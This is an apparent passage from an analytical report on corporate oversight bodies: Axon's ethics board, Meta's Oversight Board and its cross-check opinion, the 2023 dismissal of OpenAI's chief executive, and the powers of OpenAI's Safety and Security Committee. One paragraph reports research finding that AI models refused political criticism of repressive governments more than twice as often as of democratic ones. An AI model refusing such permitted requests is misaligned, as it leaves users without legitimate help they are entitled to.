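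Face recognition returned in December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing it on Axon's body cameras. Up to 50 officers were to wear the cameras for a month, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police first to to test facial recognition body cams from Axon*. The cameras compared faces with a police database but sent officers no alerts, and specialists reviewed the results afterwards. Smith promised that a person would check every match, that the system would discard faces that didn't resemble anyone in the database, and that Axon would tune it to err toward missing wanted people rather than misidentifying innocent ones.

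In 2019 the board had left room to reconsider once the technology improved, so the trial did not necessarily contradict its advice. Smith wrote that the technology had become "significantly more accurate", but he gave no error rates for different groups, the board's other condition. The old board was no longer there to judge whether Axon had met either condition. Smith said Axon was drawing on insights from the new council but did not describe its advice.

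The board had also wanted open, democratic approval before any police force adopted face recognition. Edmonton's police sent a privacy assessment to Alberta's privacy commissioner but started the trial without the commissioner's approval, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. Friedman told the Associated Press he was concerned about the lack of public debate and expert vetting, in an article carried by the Daily Herald. Smith described the trial as "early-stage field research".

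Edmonton's police planned further tests in 2026 if the first went well. Axon also moved closer to the live surveillance that the old board had opposed. In April 2026 it introduced Axon Vision, which uses AI to spot critical activity in live camera feeds (Axon, 2026). That October it announced a body camera with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models. Axon gave up little by holding back on face recognition in 2019 because hardware was limited, but those limits are probably a much weaker restraint now.

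### What the resignations achieved

The board's vote and private pleas had not stopped Axon from announcing the project, but the resignations had a quick effect. The company paused the project on the day news of them broke. Axon also faced other critics, so the resignations were not the only pressure on it. But the joint departure of nine experts showed the public that people who knew the company's plans well found them unacceptable.

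Axon was promoting armed drones again about seven months later. It had not put one on sale by September 2023, but Smith had said in June 2022 that any delivery was years away, so it is impossible to tell how much the resignations delayed the product. The pause also did not require Axon to withdraw a product that was already earning money.

Members lose their right to information when they resign, so they can resign only once. When Axon returned to face recognition in 2025, Friedman could criticise it only as an outsider, with no right to see test results or question engineers. Axon had also been free to design the replacement council, and it gave the council a narrower remit and put an executive in charge. A threat to resign can work more than once if the company believes it, but the members' accounts describe pleading with Axon and no explicit threat.

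Resigning also did not free the members from their confidentiality agreements. In January 2023 the nine published their full reasons for opposing the pilot, along with the safeguards they had designed, which they could do because Axon had already disclosed the drone in its announcement and patent filings. Axon had agreed before the resignations to a public report on the vote, but it had no standing obligation to allow one. If Axon had developed the drone without disclosing it, the members could not have told the public why they resigned.

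## Meta's Oversight Board and the duty to answer in public

Axon's ethics board could not publish anything about a product until the company had disclosed the product. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave its Oversight Board a stronger position. The board publishes its own rulings and advice, and Meta must respond publicly to the advice by a deadline.

The board is the best test of whether a duty to answer in public changes a company's behaviour, because no other company panel with a right to public answers has run for as long. However, it mostly decides what people may post, which has little to do with the safety of AI models. Meta set it up by choice, unlike the privacy committee that US regulators required at Facebook.

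### How the board works

The board began work in 2020 with academics, media veterans and civil society figures as members, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*. Meta can refer cases to the board, and users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask it to review a decision about their content. The board's rulings on individual cases bind Meta unless carrying them out could break the law, according to the Oversight Board's *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024).

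The board takes very few cases. By the end of June 2021 users had submitted about 524,000, and the board had decided 11, overturning Meta's decision in eight. But shortlisting a case could also lead Meta to correct a mistake. In October 2021 the Oversight Board reported that Meta had concluded it was wrong in 38 shortlisted cases and had corrected 35 of them.

The board also makes wider recommendations, and Meta can ask it for a policy advisory opinion on a whole rule or system. Meta does not have to follow this advice, but it must respond publicly. The bylaws originally gave it 30 days to answer recommendations, but have allowed 60 since February 2022, according to Meta.

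This duty to respond gives the board a narrow power to compel disclosure. Meta has to state whether it will follow a recommendation, so journalists and researchers can later check whether it did what it said. But Meta can leave out the data that would show whether the board was right.

The board also has a right to publish, but that right is limited in practice. Meta gives the board some information in confidence, and the board published some rulings late because it was negotiating with Meta over that information, according to Engadget's *Meta’s Oversight Board says the company’s rules are (slowly) changing*.

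The board has a weaker right to information because Meta can decline to answer its questions. Of 156 questions about the decisions published by June 2021, Meta answered 130 in full, 12 in part and 14 not at all. The board also waited eight months for access to CrowdTangle, one of Meta's analytics tools. It can order Meta to restore a post but cannot stop the company from launching a product.

### What Meta told the board about cross-check

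These limits mattered most with cross-check, Meta's programme of extra review for prominent accounts. When Meta finds that an ordinary user's post breaks the rules, it usually removes the post immediately. But if the author is on a cross-check list, the post stays up until staff have reviewed it again. Meta says the extra review prevents mistakes, such as deleting a journalist's report from a war zone.

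In early 2021 Meta, then called Facebook, asked the board to review its suspension of Donald Trump's accounts. It also asked for advice on how to treat political leaders, but did not mention its cross-check programme until the board asked whether Trump's accounts had gone through the ordinary process.

In its decision that May, the board asked Meta to explain how it chose accounts for cross-check and to report the programme's error rates. Meta said it was "implementing fully" the first request, but the board thought Meta's published explanation contained nothing meaningful about how it chose accounts. Meta refused the second request, saying its systems were not designed to measure the "small number of decisions" involved.

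In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. The cross-check programme covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. According to a 2019 internal review that the newspaper cited, up to 90% of reports about posts in the programme received no review. Tech Policy Press' *Examining Meta’s Cross-Check Program* called the scale shocking, although the programme's existence was already known.

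Meta briefed the board the day after the board called for openness. The company admitted that it should not have written "small number", though it had some basis for the phrase. It completed fewer than 10,000 cross-check reviews a day, or about 0.01% of its roughly 100 million daily attempts to enforce its rules. But many of the users on the lists had large audiences, so a few wrong decisions could affect many people. Meta also disputed the 90% figure and said it was now reviewing 84% of the listed users' posts that its first check had flagged.

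Haugen said Meta had repeatedly lied to the Oversight Board. The board used milder language on 21 October 2021, saying that Meta's team had "not been fully forthcoming" and that it was "not acceptable" for Meta to have left cross-check out of the Trump referral. It also acknowledged that it had never directly asked how large the programme was.

By then Meta had agreed to share the leaked documents and to give the board more context in future cases. In *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021), Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, had also announced that the company would ask the board for an opinion on the whole programme. The board's right to publish added to the pressure, but a whistleblower, rather than the board's questions, revealed the programme's scale.

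### Business interests and Meta's reply

The review took 14 months. The board asked Meta 74 questions. Meta answered 58 in full, 11 in part and five not at all, and some answers took months. In December 2022 the board published its findings in *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*. Meta had described cross-check as a way to advance human rights, but the board found that it "appears more directly structured to satisfy business concerns".

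The lists included "business partners", which the board understood to cover users likely to make money for Meta, either through formal deals or by keeping people on its platforms. Meta had clear criteria for adding them, but journalists and civil society groups had a less certain route onto the lists. Meta also told the board that "in the current business landscape" it generally considered wrongly removing a listed user's post worse than leaving up one that broke the rules, because of the "perception of censorship".

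A decision on a listed user's post took more than five days on average, so a post that broke the rules could stay up during the days when it spread fastest. Meta gave the board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check produced more accurate decisions than its ordinary checks. Users could not appeal to the board about roughly a third of the content in the programme.

The board made 32 recommendations. Meta replied in March 2023, within the 90 days the two had agreed for such a long list. It promised to carry out 11 in full and 15 in part, said it was still assessing one, and refused five, according to Clegg. Meta published its reasons for each, including these:

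| Recommendation | Meta's answer | Explanation or commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts protected for human rights reasons from those protected for business reasons | In part | Would do so where possible, but some accounts fit both groups |
| Stop running the programme with a backlog | In full | Promised to clear the backlog for listed accounts |
| Let users appeal to the board about all content within its remit | In full | Was building systems to allow this |
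| Give outside researchers a route to non-public data | In full | Promised to evaluate possible solutions |
| Let users apply for protection | Refused | Bad actors would try to exploit the process |
| Publicly mark protected politicians, business partners and media accounts | Refused | The marks could make accounts targets |
| Publish how many views rule-breaking posts gained during extra review | Refused | Had no plans to share this, but would work on an annual report with other figures |

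Four of the five refusals were about disclosure. Meta rejected public marks and view counts, and it would not tell people who reported a protected account that special procedures applied. It also refused to ask protected users for a separate promise to follow the rules, partly because asking would reveal who was on the lists.

Meta's security argument has some force for journalists, whom hostile groups might target. It is weaker for large advertisers, and it does not apply to total view counts, which need not identify anyone. Those counts would have shown how much harm the programme did as it protected Meta's business partners.

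The board had also asked Meta to keep business considerations out of reviews of content that mattered for human rights. Meta accepted this in part, but wrote that "business considerations will always be inherent to the overall thrust of our activities". It kept extra protection for business partners.

Meta's labels can also make its answers look more generous than they are. It labeled a recommendation on researcher access as being implemented in full, although it had promised only to look into the matter.

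In October 2026, the Oversight Board (2026) criticised Meta for mistakenly acting against an Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, before the midterm elections. It said it was unclear why Meta had not put the movement's accounts in cross-check. In its 2022 opinion, the Board had asked Meta to put users whose speech mattered to the public ahead of business partners.

### How many recommendations Meta has followed

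The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 317 recommendations since 2021 and says that 74% are complete, in progress or, according to Meta, work the company already does. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to its own count in Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026). The two totals suggest that Meta answers nearly every recommendation.

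They are much less informative about what Meta has done. The 74% includes finished work, work in progress and things Meta says it was already doing. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* reported that Meta had implemented 75% of the recommendations, which is more than the board's own figure supports.

The Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* distinguishes changes that published information demonstrates from those that Meta only reports. The 74% figure does not make this distinction, so it is not a rate of proven implementation.

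Meta also published the status of 89 recommendations it was tracking in the second half of 2025. It classed 21 as complete, 49 as in progress and 17 as long-term work, and planned no further updates on the other two. These figures cover only part of the total, and Meta assigned the categories itself. Neither count is independent, because Meta and the board both benefit from a high rate of implementation.

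Some of the changes affect far more than individual posts. Meta began labelling AI-generated content in response to the board's advice. It also made its notices to users more specific when it removes content that a government has reported as illegal. According to Turner, the share of users who received such notices rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram over a year.

Other advice has produced little. After Brazil's 2022 elections, the board asked Meta to create a way to measure how well it protects elections and to share the results. In October 2026 it complained that Meta still published totals, such as the number of accounts removed, but no measure of how well its enforcement worked. Meta can therefore go years without disclosing what the board wants the public to know and still meet its duty to answer.

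### The January 2025 policy change

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would end its US fact-checking programme and replace it with Community Notes, which users write. Meta also dropped some of its rules on hateful speech, including a ban on calling gay people mentally ill. It stopped scanning proactively for less severe violations, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). Zuckerberg said the old approach had led to "too many mistakes and too much censorship", but the company gave no data on error rates.

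It is unclear whether Meta consulted the board beforehand. Three months later, in April, the board publicly criticized Meta for acting "hastily" and made 17 recommendations about the changes. Meta later asked for the board's opinion on Community Notes. In the second half of 2025, the board agreed to advise on introducing the system in other countries, after Meta had already adopted it in the United States.

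Meta then prepared to test Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. The board saw benefits for free expression but warned of risks, according to FinanzNachrichten's *Meta* (2026). Its advice may affect how Meta introduces the system abroad, but Meta had made the main decision without needing the board's approval.

### Funding and AI in 2026

*Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026) describes the trust through which Meta pays for the board as irrevocable. If Meta dislikes a ruling, it cannot simply take back money it has already put into such a trust. But it can decide not to add more, so the board still has to worry about its next round of funding.

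In 2024 Meta promised the board at least $30 million a year for three years. In April 2026 the newsletter Platformer reported that Meta was considering whether to stop funding the board. A month later Meta added $13 million to its earlier commitments, enough to keep the board running through 2028, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. The addition is less than half of the yearly minimum Meta promised in 2024.

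The board's remit has nevertheless grown. MLex's *Meta’s account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the board issued its first ruling on a permanently disabled account. In *What We’re Working on Next*, the board's co-chair, Carozza (2026), promised more work on AI-generated content, where the board had already ruled on a fake celebrity endorsement.

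The Oversight Board has also begun to study AI models, including Meta's. In July 2026 it published research on whether models from five companies would produce political criticism. The models refused requests about repressive governments more than twice as often as requests about more democratic ones, according to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta’s Oversight Board says* (2026). The board called on the companies to be more open about this. But its binding power covers content and accounts on Meta's social platforms, so it cannot order Meta to change a model or delay its release.

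### How far the board reaches into the business

Critics often say that Meta's business model is beyond the board's reach. They also say the board corrects only marginal decisions, which is too harsh. AI labels and clearer notices affect very large numbers of users, and the cross-check opinion exposed how commercial interests shaped Meta's enforcement.

Meta agreed to improve cross-check but continued to give business partners special treatment, and it kept the most revealing figures private. In 2025, it also changed its approach to moderation on its own authority. The board is not known to have made Meta give up a large source of revenue, and its powers were not designed for that.

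Verfassungsblog's *Articulating Legitimacy through Policy Recommendations* (2022) credits the board with directly criticising Meta for putting corporate interests first, but argues that the board's own structure repeats some of the design choices it condemned.

The board accepts part of the criticism. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* describes its relationship with Meta as constant advocacy and negotiation, and admits that the board "never gets as much access or influence as it would like". It also credits Meta with voluntarily taking on risks and obligations that no other social media company has accepted. The board would like to work with other companies, but by April 2026 Meta had declined to move forward with that plan, according to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*.

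## How OpenAI's nonprofit board used its power, 2015 to 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company and could decide who ran it, whereas Meta's Oversight Board can overrule Meta on individual posts but has no say over its leadership. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The only reason it gave publicly was that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later it agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

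### The charity and its Charter

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. They did not want Google, which answers to shareholders, to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Donors gave the charity $130.5 million, according to *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal and AI experts, nonprofit representatives and former employees. OpenAI said in its application for charity status that it did not plan to enter joint ventures with for-profit organisations or help develop commercial products, according to a 2024 Associated Press story.

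In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty" was to humanity. It also feared a race to AGI that left no time for safety precautions, so it committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

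The promise let OpenAI judge for itself whether a rival was safe enough and close enough, and settle the details case by case. The Charter did not require OpenAI to explain its judgment to anyone, so outsiders could not have known whether it was keeping the promise. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI issued new principles in April 2026 that omitted the promise.

### The capped-profit company

By 2019 OpenAI had decided that donations could not pay for the computing power it needed. It later said it had estimated the cost at about $10 billion. It therefore created OpenAI LP, a limited partnership in which investors and employees could earn a return. In a limited partnership, the general partner makes the decisions and the limited partners supply money. OpenAI LP's general partner was a company that the charity wholly owned, so the charity's board controlled the business. According to *Board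 Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024), Microsoft invested in a further subsidiary, which the same company managed.

OpenAI (2019) announced that its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and that anything above that would go to the charity. It negotiated later caps with each investor, and Altman said in 2021 that they were down to single-digit multiples, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post on an online forum. OpenAI said it wanted to remove the incentive to risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous in pursuit of unlimited profit. But a cap of 100 times leaves plenty of incentive to earn the profit below it, so it probably did little to restrain commercial decisions while the company was young.

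Only a minority of the charity's directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI also promised that most directors would be independent, but it defined independence only as holding no equity in the business. Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, calls this definition narrow. A director could meet it and still have other ties to the company. Reid Hoffman, for example, sat on the board in 2019 while his charitable foundation was an investor.

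OpenAI warned investors, in boxes at the start of their paperwork, that the duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit, and that the partnership might never make one. It also told investors in Microsoft's chosen subsidiary that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". These terms limited what investors could demand in court, but they did not stop an investor from hiring OpenAI's staff, or the staff from leaving.

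In May 2023 Altman told Congress that OpenAI's structure kept it focused on its long-term mission. The following month he told Bloomberg it was important that the board could fire him.

### What the board could decide, see and publish

No investor could vote the directors out. The charity's only members were its directors, who elected the board, according to OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023. Confino (2023) pointed out in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that the directors could also dismiss Altman without asking Microsoft. Their control of the business in principle let them block a release, but there is no sign that management needed their approval for each one.

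The board had a right to information, but in practice directors had few ways to check what management told them, so they depended largely on the executives they were supposed to supervise. According to the charity's tax return, the independent directors were unpaid and worked an average of three hours a week. The charity had two employees in 2023 and recorded $7,685 in legal fees, although its subsidiaries may have paid for other legal advice.

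The directors could issue a statement in the charity's name if they agreed on one. But none of OpenAI's published commitments required them to explain a decision or report a safety concern, and they did not usually do so. OpenAI had said in its Charter that it expected to publish less of its research over time for safety and security reasons, while sharing more work on safety, policy and standards.

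OpenAI also became less open about its own governance. Its early tax returns said that the public could see its governing documents, financial statements and conflict-of-interest policy on request. Wired reported in January 2024 that when it had asked for them the month before, OpenAI replied that its policy had changed and supplied only a limited financial statement. In its tax return for 2023, which Altman signed, OpenAI wrote that no documents were available "except as required by law".

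Some of these details are public because US law still requires a charity to release its annual tax return and its application for tax exemption. The withdrawn promise covered governance documents, so keeping it would have let outsiders check the directors' powers and how OpenAI handled conflicts of interest. It would not have revealed why the directors had come to distrust Altman, because the promise did not cover safety findings.

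### What the directors say they did not know

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and one of the directors who dismissed Altman, said on a podcast in May 2024 that he had for years withheld information, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright (Fortune, 2024). She said the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. If she is right, the board could not have used its release veto on ChatGPT, OpenAI's most important product, because it did not know about the launch beforehand.

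Toner also said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. This charge is more serious than the silence about ChatGPT, because a board that receives wrong information may see no reason to ask more questions.

Toner also said that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. He had given up control of the fund a month before the interview, according to another article in Fortune (2024). In its tax return for 2023, OpenAI said that directors had to disclose potential conflicts every year and that it monitored compliance. If Toner's account is correct, this process failed to alert the board to his ownership of the fund.

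Toner and Altman had also fallen out over a paper she co-wrote in October 2023. It described how ChatGPT's release had created urgency among competitors, who then tried to speed up or bypass their internal safety and ethics reviews. Toner said Altman lied to other directors while trying to push her off the board. Earlier newspaper reports matched her claim, according to Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*.

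All of this comes from one side of a bitter dispute, six months after Toner lost her seat. But another former director, Tasha McCauley, had joined her in criticising OpenAI's governance in an article for *The Economist* two days before the podcast appeared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board had nine directors at the start of 2023, but three left between February and May and the board did not replace them. Four of the remaining six voted to dismiss Altman: Toner, McCauley, the technology entrepreneur Adam D'Angelo, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. On a board of nine, they would have needed a fifth vote for a majority.

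On Friday 17 November the board announced that Altman would leave as chief executive and as a director. It said it had concluded, after a "deliberative review process", that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its work (OpenAI, 2023). It gave no examples. When the Associated Press (2023) asked what the alleged lack of candour was about, the company did not immediately respond.

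The board made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive and said it had "utmost confidence" in her. It also removed Brockman as chairman but said he would stay at the company. He quit the same day, and news followed of three more departures, including the director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

Over the weekend Murati backed the effort to bring Altman and Brockman back, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. So within two days the board had lost the support of the leader it had chosen. On Sunday 19 November it replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the company that became the video service Twitch, but still gave the public no details.

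By Monday 20 November Microsoft had hired Altman and Brockman. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Aprill and colleagues cite a Wired report that put the share at 95%. The employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs, and complained that the board had never given them written evidence for its allegations. Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, also signed the letter.

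The employees also had money at stake. OpenAI had been seeking a valuation of $80 billion to $90 billion in a sale of existing shares that would let staff cash out some of their holdings. A mass departure or a long fight over leadership could have ruined the sale.

Late on Tuesday 21 November OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman's return. According to the tax return, it formally took effect on 29 November, when Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, Bret Taylor, a former head of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at that point, but Microsoft, the largest investor, gained a non-voting observer and could follow the board's discussions for the first time.

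### The law firm's review and Musk's lawsuit

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report. The lawyers concluded that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down. They found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They did not think concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had driven the decision. Altman rejoined the board that month. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024), a website on AI litigation, noted that when Toner gave her interview in May, Taylor sent the podcast a response citing the review.

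The summary does not show whether the directors were right, because a board may lawfully dismiss a chief executive even if his conduct does not require it. Two of the three directors on the board that commissioned the review had joined it as part of the deal that brought Altman back, so outsiders have reason to want the full report. Without it, they cannot tell which of Toner's examples the lawyers examined or what Altman said in reply.

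More evidence came out through a lawsuit filed in 2024 by Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning to moneymaking without his knowledge after he had put $38 million into OpenAI. He wanted Altman removed, the for-profit structure undone and $150 billion in damages paid to a charitable trust, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) and Fortune (2026).

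Sutskever said in a deposition for the case that, before the dismissal, he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. The directors therefore had detailed written allegations when they published their short phrase about candour.

At the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, several witnesses described Altman as untruthful, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Jury Hands Victory to Sam Altman and OpenAI in the High-Stakes Trial*. On 18 May, after deliberating for about two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the advisory verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She also dismissed his claim against Microsoft. Musk's lawyers reserved the right to appeal, according to IBTimes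 UK's *Jury Throws Out Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit in Under Two Hours*.

Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explained that the jurors did not decide the merits of Musk's case. Criticism of Altman's honesty entered the court record, but there was no ruling on it or on whether the board had been right to dismiss him. Musk owns a rival AI company, so he had a commercial interest in damaging OpenAI's reputation.

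### Why the board gave way

Commercial pressure mattered. Aprill and colleagues argue that the employees' letter might have meant more if the signatories had not stood to profit from the company's valuation. They also take Microsoft's quick hiring of Altman as a sign that it saw huge profit potential in OpenAI's work. According to *OpenAI governance by force*, investor research from Sacra, Microsoft had leverage without a board seat because OpenAI depended on it for capital and computing power. The consumer group Public Citizen asked California's Attorney General to investigate whether the for-profit company had in effect taken control of the charity.

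The letter does not show how many people signed for the money, though. Some employees may have signed because they admired Altman or thought the directors were wrecking the company. The financial pressure was also foreseeable, since the press had reported the planned share sale two months earlier. The directors could have prepared for it by securing the support of executives and staff and choosing a permanent successor before they acted.

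The board's silence made the pressure harder to resist. Because the directors gave no clear reasons for firing Altman, he looked like the victim of "a bunch of clumsy amateurs", as Fortune put it. Employees, customers and journalists had to choose between a leader they knew and directors who would not explain themselves. The customers and journalists had no financial stake in Altman's return and might have been open to the board's case.

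The dismissal may also have been a mistake. WilmerHale's finding that Altman's conduct did not require his removal gives this view some support. Aprill and colleagues defend the directors, arguing that their legal duty was to the charity's purpose. If the directors believed that Altman was obstructing their supervision, they acted responsibly, even if they misjudged him.

Toner has said the board acted to protect its ability to supervise the company, not to slow down OpenAI's work. The directors were not trying to stop a particular model or disclose a particular danger, so the episode is weaker evidence that profit overrides safety than it first appears. It is good evidence that a board's legal control can fail when staff and a major investor can take the business elsewhere.

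Money probably gave Altman's supporters the power to reverse his dismissal, and because the board stayed silent, almost nobody had a reason to oppose them. Few of the people choosing sides that week knew the directors' case, so whether he deserved to be dismissed may have had little effect on the outcome.

### What an early statement of reasons could have changed

The directors could have published dated examples along with the dismissal, though nobody can know how staff and investors would have reacted. ChatGPT's launch was the easiest example to disclose, since many employees would have known whether the board had been told beforehand. The claim about safety processes would have mattered more, and OpenAI's safety staff could have judged whether it was plausible.

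If those examples had been public, some employees would probably have waited before signing the letter. Murati might have found it harder to call for Altman's return, and Microsoft might have wanted an inquiry before hiring him. The Attorneys General of California and Delaware, who can enforce a charity's duties, would have had specific allegations to pursue.

Disclosing Toner's examples in the first few days might still not have saved the board. If one in four of the signatories had held back, about 71% of the staff would still have threatened to leave, enough to cripple a company. Some employees would have dismissed the ChatGPT complaint because the product had been so successful. Altman kept his job when Toner made her examples public in 2024, but by then he had a new board and had received a favourable review, so this is little evidence of how people would have reacted in the first few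 days.

The directors may also have had good reasons for caution. Altman could have sued them over an accusation they could not prove, and the details might have exposed colleagues who had complained in confidence. Toner said two executives had reported "psychological abuse" by Altman to the board. The directors could have left such complaints out of a statement and relied on events they had witnessed.

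A rule adopted in advance might have helped more than a fuller announcement when the board dismissed Altman. If the charity's bylaws had required the board to publish its reasons within two days of dismissing a chief executive, the directors would have had to gather evidence and take legal advice before they voted. They might have found their case too weak to publish and kept Altman. The rule could also have deterred them from acting on a sound case that relied on confidential sources, so it would have needed an exception for those sources.

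## What OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is entitled to do

In May 2024, six months after Sam Altman returned as chief executive, OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Altman was a member, so he was helping to supervise his own decisions. He has since left the committee, and it has gained the power to halt a model's release. It can also demand reports from OpenAI's managers. But no public document gives it the right to publish its findings or make the company publish them.

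### From advisers to a board committee

At first the SSC only made recommendations. It spent 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety and security processes, and in September 2024 the board adopted its proposals, including one that made the SSC an independent board oversight committee, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Zico Kolter, who heads Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, became its chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 and kept his seat; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

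OpenAI's leaders would now brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases and report to it on models already in use. The committee could, "along with the full board", delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. That wording left unclear whether the committee could delay a release if the rest of the board disagreed. OpenAI's only promise on openness was to look for more ways to share and explain its safety work.

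In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The Attorneys General of California and Delaware objected, and in May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

### The restructuring agreements

In October 2025, the two Attorneys General let the restructuring go ahead on conditions. California's conditions are in a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025). Delaware's are very similar, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In the table, "the nonprofit" is the OpenAI Foundation and "the company" is OpenAI Group PBC.

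| Condition | Who holds the right | Type of power |
|---|---|---|
| On safety and security, the company's directors and the SSC may consider only the mission | Nobody; it limits the directors | None, but it governs how the SSC uses its veto |
| The SSC stays with the nonprofit and must approve the company's safety and security actions | SSC | Release veto |
| The SSC can require safety measures, up to halting a release | SSC | Release veto |
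| The SSC's chair can attend all meetings of the company's board and receives its papers | SSC's chair | Information right |
| The nonprofit gets access to the company's research, models and employees | Nonprofit | Information right |
| The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them | Nonprofit | None directly |
| Within a year, at least two directors, including the SSC's chair, serve only on the nonprofit's board | Nobody; it is a membership rule | None |
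| Senior company staff meet California's Attorney General quarterly, and nonprofit directors do so twice a year | Attorney General | Information right |
| The nonprofit gives 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a cut in its own rights | Attorney General | Information right |
| The company publishes a report on its progress towards its mission at least once a year | Attorney General, who can enforce it | Narrow power to compel disclosure |

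The release veto is the SSC's strongest power. The committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, so managers cannot settle an argument by showing that the model passed its tests.

The mission rule also goes further than ordinary PBC law, because OpenAI's directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests at all when they decide on safety and security. If disclosing a flaw counts as a safety matter, they cannot lawfully keep the flaw quiet to protect sales. But the company's articles of incorporation do not define "safety and security decisions", as Aguilar and Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. Both belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations.

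Kolter is entitled to whatever the company regularly sends its directors, plus anything else it sends them about safety. This right does not cover information that managers keep from the directors, as Helen Toner says they did with ChatGPT's launch. The nonprofit could obtain such information through its right of access to the staff, research and models it reasonably needs for its mission, and its board settles disputes with the company about what is reasonable. However, the right of access belongs to that board, so the committee may need the board's support to use it.

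California's Attorney General must also receive advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority. The memorandum gives him no veto over such a change, but he can take a dispute over its terms to court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without his consent.

### What the committee can publish

Neither Attorney General asked for the SSC to have a right to publish. The closest thing in the agreements is the company's yearly public report, which is more frequent and more public than the report Delaware requires of every PBC. But the company writes the report itself, and the report is meant to "demonstrate its progress toward its mission". The company could probably do that without mentioning a failed safety test or a disagreement with the SSC.

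The committee might be able to use its veto to get a problem published. It could refuse to approve a release until the company disclosed a flaw, or argue that a public warning is a safety measure, since customers who know about a flaw can protect themselves. Both readings of its powers seem reasonable, but no public text confirms them. The first would work only before a release, so it wouldn't help if the problem came from a model that OpenAI never planned to sell.

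The nonprofit's directors defined the SSC's authority in a written consent dated 15 September 2024, the day before OpenAI announced the independent committee. Both Attorneys General relied on this consent, which is the document most likely to settle what the SSC is entitled to do, but it is private. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (November 2025), from the campaigners behind the open letter *Not for Private Gain*, called on OpenAI to publish it immediately. The statement also expressed hope that the Attorneys General would require written records, made at the time, of the committee's reasons for important decisions.

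A second document, the contract that gives the SSC its approval right, must go to California's Attorney General, but the memorandum does not require OpenAI to publish it. Without these texts, outsiders cannot tell how many members must agree to halt a release, whether members must keep their findings confidential, or what happens if the company ignores the committee.

### Who decides inside the company

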